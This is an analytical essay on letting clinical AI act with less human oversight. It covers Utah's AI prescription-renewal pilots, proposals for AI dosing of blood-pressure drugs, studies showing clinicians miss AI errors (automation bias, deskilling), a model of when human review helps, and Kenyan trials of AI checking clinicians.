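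Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, says the company can adjust the system to approve more requests. That would spare patients some delay, but the results so far come from the more cautious version, so a less cautious one would need to be tested separately.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. A physician had approved every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about service at all hours and in several languages.

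### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. They objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting them, and warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, whose general position on AI is similar, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards.

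The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a physician reviews every refill, and notes that medical professionals vetted the pilot before launch. The first argument is sound for phase one but does not address what happens when that review stops. The board only advises the department and could not halt the pilot itself. It has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office.

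### Utah's other pilots

Utah's agreement with Legion Health on psychiatric drug refills sets numerical pass marks, unlike its original agreement with Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the software more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The software must hand the case to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

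Doctronic's early results would fail the 98% test, even with a second physician's opinion counted in its favour. The problem may be with Doctronic or with the test, since another physician might also fail if physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten. Such a high pass mark could also encourage a company to choose easy cases or lenient reviewers. Recording how serious each disagreement was would be more informative, and Utah does have Doctronic rate its disagreements by risk.

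Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its software chooses a new treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that adults with acne can get a first prescription for a cream or other topical drug. The software uses photographs of the face and structured questions, can choose only from preapproved treatments, and does not cover severe acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues the prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

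A first batch of 100 is smaller than the 250 required for refills, although starting a treatment normally calls for more judgement than continuing one. The low stakes of acne creams probably explain the difference. The office says it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo.

The same article describes two further pilots that had not begun by early October: prescription refills by August AI, and exercise and care plans for women's pelvic floor therapy by Expect Fitness. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes another Utah project, which tests whether dental hygienists using AI to read X-rays can make certain diagnoses without a dentist. That project shifts authority from dentists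 to hygienists rather than to the software alone.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals and several permanent arrangements. One would license software much like a physician, after FDA-evaluated training and a "digital residency" under state monitoring. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

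### Prescribing for high blood pressure

Renewing a lisinopril prescription is a smaller task than deciding the dose. In November 2025 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) brought together people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies to discuss AI that would set doses. Its February 2026 report begins with the poor results of current care. About 120 million American adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four has it under control, although effective drugs are generally cheap.

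The participants argued that evidence should compare autonomous AI with the care patients actually receive rather than with guideline care, because only about half of patients get guideline care and some get no treatment at all.

I find this persuasive as an argument about which trial to run, but less so as an argument for a lower standard. If each region compares AI with its own current care, a poor county could accept software that a well-staffed city hospital rejects, and the patients with the fewest options would have the weakest protection. Pharmacists can also manage blood pressure by telephone under a protocol, so a trial that compared AI only with current care could make the software look better than it is. Better average blood pressure control might also hide harm to a few patients, such as older people who faint when their pressure falls too far.

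PHTI would address that last problem with a safety floor, a limit on harm that a system must stay within however good its average results are. Regulators would tighten the limit if adverse events rose. The participants also wanted to judge systems by outcomes, such as how long it takes to control a patient's blood pressure, and to evaluate the whole workflow, including any human oversight.

There is less evidence for removing the clinician than PHTI implies. The randomised trials it cites tested software that advised clinicians, who still made the decisions. The nearest example at a higher level of autonomy is a lifestyle coaching programme that lowered blood pressure in a study with no control group. Neither the trials nor this study shows that software can safely raise a dose of lisinopril without a clinician's approval. The participants disagreed about how much evidence to require and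 whether to begin with low-risk patients or those who could benefit most.

A federal programme may supply some of the missing evidence. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health announced an effort to develop the first FDA-authorised agentic AI that can provide specialist care for heart disease around the clock. Unlike Utah's pilots, such a system would need the FDA's authorisation before it reached the market.

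### Conditions that recur and conditions that differ

| | Eye test | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect diabetic eye disease | Renew drugs from a list of about 190 | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start topical acne treatment |
| Permission | FDA | Utah | Utah | Utah |
| Before it works alone | Trial with 900 people | Physician approves 250 prescriptions per drug group | Physician approves 250 requests | Physician approves for 100 patients |
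| Pass mark | 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | None in the original agreement | Over 98% agreement | Not published in the state's summary |
| Next stage | General sale | All renewals for 1,000 patients reviewed afterwards | 1,000 requests reviewed afterwards, over 99% agreement | 500 patients, reviewed daily |

All four systems have a narrow task and a list of patients or drugs that they may not handle. They finish only the cases that look straightforward and pass the rest to a clinician. This leaves the hard decisions to people, but the most dangerous errors are then in cases that only appear straightforward. The refill agent escalates a patient with a worrying symptom to a physician, but if nobody mentions a patient's high potassium, a physician may never see that patient.

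Regulators and physicians also largely agree that the company should bear some of the liability. The eye test's developer accepted liability, Utah requires insurance, and AMA policy, which Tyroch reproduces, holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures. PHTI's participants thought companies might have to accept liability before health systems would allow more autonomy. Utah still puts a physician's name on every prescription, but no physician signs the eye test's diagnosis.

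The cases differ most in when developers must produce evidence. The eye test's developer had to finish a trial with an independent standard before selling the product. Utah lets a company gather evidence while it treats patients, with physicians' approval as protection at first. Utah's approach produces information about ordinary patients sooner. Phase one adds little risk if the physicians review carefully, but patients in phase two take on more risk.

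## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors?

A clinician's approval protects a patient only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that clinicians often miss its errors. In one simulation, primary care physicians missed two thirds of the flawed messages that an AI system had drafted. In another study, physicians who had completed a course on using AI critically still diagnosed less accurately when its advice contained errors. Most of these experiments used invented patients and more errors than a working clinic would tolerate, so the exact rates may differ in practice.

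### Checking an agent's work

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested clinicians on orders that an agent prepared. The closest experiments, both from 2026, involve people using agents for other work.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent sometimes did the job correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, a fault in work that looked fine. The researchers tracked where participants looked and what they did, and asked how confident they felt. Participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some saw such evidence but misread it.

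For example, a nurse might make a generic check that a lisinopril renewal matches the old prescription in drug, dose and quantity. That check would not reveal that the potassium result on file is fourteen months old.

The agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) operated a computer for the user and listed its steps with summaries. People reading this list missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A hospital that asked staff which of two review screens they trusted more could easily choose the wrong one.

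Clinicians might do better than these users because they have years of training and answer for their mistakes. The trials with physicians provide only limited support for this.

### Physicians given wrong advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians had trained in using AI and could consult or ignore the recommendations. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of how reliable the recommendation was. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group shown the ratings scored 7.6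 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A red light gives a physician reason to doubt the advice but does not supply the right diagnosis, which the physician still has to work out. The result therefore suggests that the physicians without the ratings could probably have caught some of the errors they missed.

The same researchers had measured the harm from flawed advice a year earlier, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, they randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases and could also use conventional references. According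 to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

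These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong, sometimes perhaps because they never looked at the recommendation. On that estimate, they were still wrong about four times as often as colleagues with sound advice.

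The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

### Physicians editing drafts

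At A2, an error in a draft takes effect unless the reviewer spots it.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that flags likely errors in AI summaries of medical records. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians without the flags found 50.4% of the important omissions. With the flags, their own detection rose to 60.3%.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. Ten resident physicians edited the summaries, with ten minutes to study each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found that the AI ones were more complete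 but contained somewhat more confabulations, or invented statements.

The lighter editing was partly justified, since the AI drafts left out less. But the residents also left in some invented statements. They did not know which drafts came from the AI, so deference to a machine is unlikely to explain this. A more likely explanation is that the false statements read as well as the true ones. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, William Small, who led the study, warns that AI can persuade clinicians that its output is correct.

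Biro and colleagues (2025) came closest to a clinician's daily work by simulating a message inbox. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. For each flawed draft, at least 13 physicians missed the problem, so the result was not due to one unusually difficult message.

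In a survey, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, even though about two of every three flawed replies would have gone out uncorrected. A clinic that judged its inbox tool by surveying its users would therefore have found little wrong.

The estimate is rough because it comes from 20 physicians in one hospital system and four flawed drafts. A different set of errors could have produced a rate of 40% or 80%. Even at 40%, physician approval would be a much weaker safeguard than most policies assume.

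### Earlier experiments with medical images

Researchers knew about this problem before language models reached clinics. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) examined a commonly proposed solution, showing clinicians an explanation of the software's output. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states took part. They worked through nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Some cases included output from an AI model, and in some instances the researchers had systematically biased the model. For example, one version overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind the model's answer.

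Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. Some highlighted areas had nothing to do with pneumonia, which should have been a warning, but most clinicians evidently did not use it.

This raises doubts about rules that rely on a reviewer's understanding, such as the FDA's exemption for decision support and the EU's Article 14. But the study is stronger evidence against highlighted images than against other explanations. Deciding whether a coloured patch on an X-ray justifies a diagnosis takes expertise and effort, whereas anyone who renews lisinopril can compare a potassium result with the protocol's limit.

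Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects a reviewer. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions. All of the first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

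| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop may overstate how far wrong advice pulled radiologists below their unaided level, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The three groups performed about equally well when the suggestions were correct but very differently when they were wrong, so a hospital could not have identified its best reviewers from cases where the software was right. Even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

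### Why errors get past reviewers

Errors are rare, at least when counted by the sentence. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences written by an AI note-taking system. They found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and invented content at a rate of 1.47%, which means a physician would read about 68 sentences for every invention.

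Many AI-written notes contain errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial note-taking products on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products documented physical examinations in consultations that had taken place by telephone. The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly possible errors are judged. Fox and colleagues used AI models to verify them, and changing only the models' instructions could move the share confirmed as errors from 9.3% to 79.0%.

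Errors can be common per note but rare per sentence. A physician who signs 20 notes a day might see six that contain errors, scattered among hundreds of accurate sentences. Staying alert is probably harder with refills. If one renewal in 500 were wrong, a nurse approving 100 a day would see one error a week, and each day without one would give her more reason to stop looking. The planted-error experiments do not reproduce these conditions. In some of them, a quarter to a half of the items were flawed, so participants had more reminders to stay alert than a nurse would.

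Time pressure makes a thorough check less likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Qazi's study had more than twelve minutes per case and still followed bad advice. The effort of checking may matter as much as the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. For example, a physician can catch a wrong dose by reading the prescription, but has to search the chart to discover that nobody has measured the patient's potassium since the last dose increase.

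Clinicians have also long used clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking. This doesn't work with language models, which write true and false sentences in the same fluent, assured style. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The NYU results are consistent with the idea but don't prove it.

Anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, is another difficulty. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. At A2, the reviewer always sees the AI's output first, because the task starts with a finished draft. Someone who opens a 90-day lisinopril renewal is likely to ask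 whether anything is wrong with it. It is easier to answer "no" to that question than to the question of whether the patient should be taking lisinopril at all.

Omissions should be the hardest errors to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A reply to a patient with chest pain can contain only true sentences and still fail to tell her to call an ambulance. Software struggles with omissions too. Fox and colleagues, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), tested AI models as automatic checkers of clinical notes by showing them flawed notes and their clean versions. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the checkers gave the flawed note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the checker. When the flaw was a removed fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

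There is little evidence that clinicians, like software, miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught both at about the same rate. However, the study included only four flawed drafts, too few to settle the question, and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds. Clinicians may also be better than software at noticing omissions, since a physician who has treated many people with chest pain expects to see the sentence about the ambulance.

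### From simulations to real clinics

A simulation can measure how often reviewers miss an error, but the risk to patients also depends on how often the AI makes such errors, whether a pharmacist or the patient catches them later, and how much harm the uncaught ones cause. If 1% of drafts were flawed and physicians missed 66.6% of those, about seven in every 1,000 drafts would go out uncorrected, and some of those would do no harm.

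Physicians in a study could review less carefully than usual because they have never met the patient and know that nobody will suffer from a mistake. But they also know that researchers are watching, and they have no waiting room full of people, which could make them more careful. Researchers choose errors that experts agree are errors, while some errors in practice are matters of judgment. As models improve, the remaining mistakes will be rarer and may be less obvious, so results from 2023 or 2025 could underestimate how difficult reviewing has become.

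Studies of live systems look more reassuring, though none directly measured how many errors reviewers caught. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. But a physician can shorten a draft and make its greeting warmer without noticing that the advice is wrong, which is why Biro and colleagues counted only edits that fixed the error.

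*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the AI's assessments. The conclusion is reasonable if it means physicians were not copying wholesale. But the errors that matter for oversight are the few wrong suggestions accepted among many right ones, and these would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

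epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study in which physicians used AI text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges. Hughes quotes the study's conclusion that, with guardrails, such agentic workflows "may be deployed safely". This study has a different weakness because its detailed safety ratings, which cover 100 of the summaries, came from the physicians who reviewed them. Physicians can't report errors they didn't see, so the results would look much the same whether they caught nearly all the errors or missed many. To find out how many they missed, a hospital would need someone else to check a sample of the approved notes against the record.

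### Does the ability to review last?

All of these experiments tested clinicians who had learned medicine without AI. If relying on software weakens clinicians' own skills, their review of its output could work in the first year but fail by the fifth. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

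Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. They compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 from the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

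The study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed over that winter. Zhou notes that the published account doesn't make clear whether patients were chosen at random for colonoscopy without AI. If staff sent patients who were more likely to have polyps to AI-assisted colonoscopy, endoscopists would find fewer adenomas in the remaining patients even if their skills hadn't changed. The researchers also didn't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, and endoscopists find less when they hurry. The starting detection rate was also below the American target of 35%.

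The later group contained more men (45% compared with 38%), and men are more likely to have adenomas. This difference should have raised detection slightly, which counts against the critics. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which suggests that any drop in detection was mostly in less dangerous growths.

The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates dropped most in centres that had started with higher rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled endoscopists are susceptible. The pattern could equally be regression to the mean, since a centre whose rate was unusually high by luck in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next.

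Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change in habits of attention seems more likely. Zhou and others cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. If endoscopists kept this habit when working without AI, they would miss polyps they could still recognise.

A Norwegian trial is consistent with that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced ones, it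 rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after removal, though the difference between the first and last figures was not significant after adjustment.

The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI by the time of the final measurement, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once clinicians stop using the software. That would be reassuring for training, but not for a clinic that keeps using AI and expects staff to cope when it fails. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

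A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists over three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved. The study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI system. A letter responding to it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter proposes that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That seems too strong a conclusion from a non-randomised comparison, particularly as the pooled studies Zhou cites found slightly more advanced growths with AI than without.

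Learning with AI from the start might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures than those who had not, but they studied only six people.

The colonoscopy studies suggest that lasting deskilling is possible but don't prove it. The risk may be greater with clinical AI agents. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and examines the whole bowel, and so keeps practising. When an agent handles prescription refills, the physician stops making those decisions, and new staff may never learn to make them.

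## Is care better with a clinician in the loop than with the AI alone?

A clinician who reviews an AI system's output can correct its mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. As the system improves, the clinician has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule a correct answer, so review that once helped can begin to do harm. By late 2026, AI systems were diagnosing written cases much more accurately than physicians. This doesn't show that they do better without a physician, and few studies have tested that directly.

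### When review improves accuracy

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of cases it gets right. Let *c* be the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *o* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one, for instance by refusing a renewal that the patient should have. After review, the right answers are the AI's right answers that the reviewer left alone, plus the wrong ones that the reviewer fixed:

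final accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore helps only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a* · *o*

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes an average of 20 of the AI's 50 errors and spoils 28.5 of its 950 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. This reviewer is about 13 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but still lowers accuracy because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

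| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Fixed per 1,000 cases | Spoiled per 1,000 cases | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 3% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 95% | 40% | 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.15% |
| 95% | 60% | 3% | 30 | 28.5 | 95.15% |
| 95% | 40% | 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 96.05% |
| 99% | 40% | 3% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.43% |

A reviewer helps when the AI's accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *o*), which is about 93% with the values in the worked example, and does harm when it is higher.

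A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and an *o* of zero, so accuracy doesn't change. Pure automation bias therefore wastes time and gives false reassurance but does no other harm. If a clinician instead ignores the AI and decides alone, the final accuracy is the clinician's own, which is an improvement only if the clinician is more accurate than the software. A reviewer who accepts most outputs and can tell which ones to question can improve the final accuracy even when the software is more accurate than the reviewer.

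Researchers have measured *c* more often than *o*. In the inbox simulation, physicians fixed about a third of the flawed drafts. Doctronic's early results in Utah give a rough idea of *o*. If the second physician was always right about the renewals that the first one questioned, the first would have held up about 6% of renewals unnecessarily. With these two figures, the break-even accuracy is about 85%. That number is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tasks and asking for more information is not the same as refusing, but it suggests that *o* can be large enough to matter.

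The two rates also tend to rise and fall together. A clinic that tells its nurses to be more suspicious will probably catch more errors but also delay more good prescriptions.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. Multiplying the left side of the condition by the average harm of the errors the reviewer corrects, and the right side by the average harm of those the reviewer introduces, accounts for this. In the worked example, review is worthwhile if the corrected errors are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the introduced ones. That seems likely for lisinopril, because a wrongly delayed renewal usually means a few days' wait, whereas unnoticed high potassium can put a patient in hospital.

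But this defence of review holds only if the reviewer catches the dangerous errors. A nurse who catches every wrong quantity but misses every outdated potassium result has a fairly high *c* but prevents almost no harm.

### AI and physicians on written cases

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, choose which tests to order, and revise their working diagnosis as results come in. This is closer to clinical practice than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to find the important facts itself.

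MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary care, since journals pick unusual cases. On both sets of cases, the physicians worked individually, with no specialist team to consult.

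Neither comparison had a physician review MAI-DxO's answers, so *c* and *o* cannot be calculated from the gap, and Microsoft's results are compatible with review either raising or lowering accuracy. The system was 80% accurate on the emergency cases. A physician who corrected 40% of its errors and spoiled 3% of its right answers would raise accuracy to 85.6%, despite scoring only 47% alone. If the same physician spoiled 15% of the right answers, accuracy would fall to 76%.

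The usual starting point for this question is an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

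The physicians could consult the chatbot however they liked but were not reviewing its answers, so their lower scores do not show that physician review makes the AI's answers worse. Of the 50 physicians, 14 had used such a tool at most once before, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the prompt that produced the AI's 92%. Possible explanations include poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of them. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight.

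*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing review, using the same cases and a customised GPT-4 that presented its own analysis alongside the physician's. Of the 70 physicians, some saw the AI's opinion first and scored 85%. The others scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results section but 90% in its abstract, and neither group's final score differed significantly from the AI's. The better workflow removed most of the loss, but the physicians still added nothing measurable to the AI's score. Those who saw its opinion first spent more than ten minutes on each case.

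In the group that answered first, the AI acted as a second reader. After physicians saw its opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. This worked so well because the physicians started at 75%, which left many errors to correct.

Results on treatment questions are similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 92 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those who could not. A later study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's o1. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. On the treatment questions, o1 alone scored 89%, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34%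 for physicians without it. The gap between 89% and 41% is a poor argument against involving physicians, because much of it may be due to the difference between GPT-4 and o1.

| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, treatment | 34% | 41% (GPT-4) | 89% (o1) |
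| MAI-DxO, complex cases | 36% | Not tested | 83% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 47% | Not tested | 80% |

At least one result points in the other direction. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the model alone. According to the paper, researchers have rarely demonstrated this. The students were less expert than the physicians in the other trials, so the ability to improve on an AI's answer evidently doesn't depend on expertise alone.

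### Kenyan clinics where the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. With its tool, AI Consult, the clinician makes the decisions and OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes in the background, which reverses the usual arrangement of a clinician checking an AI. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before going on but may leave the decision unchanged.

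*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The results imply that, without the tool, roughly a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error.

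OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers also judged notes rather than patients, so software that prompts a clinician to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool benefits patients. Their randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. An expert panel again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics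 and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect changes direction with the adjustment, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

Treatment failures are rare in primary care. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would therefore need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

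The Penda studies show that an AI can improve a clinician's decisions, since errors fell while clinicians kept control. Neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they don't show whether keeping a human in the loop improves on the AI's own decisions.

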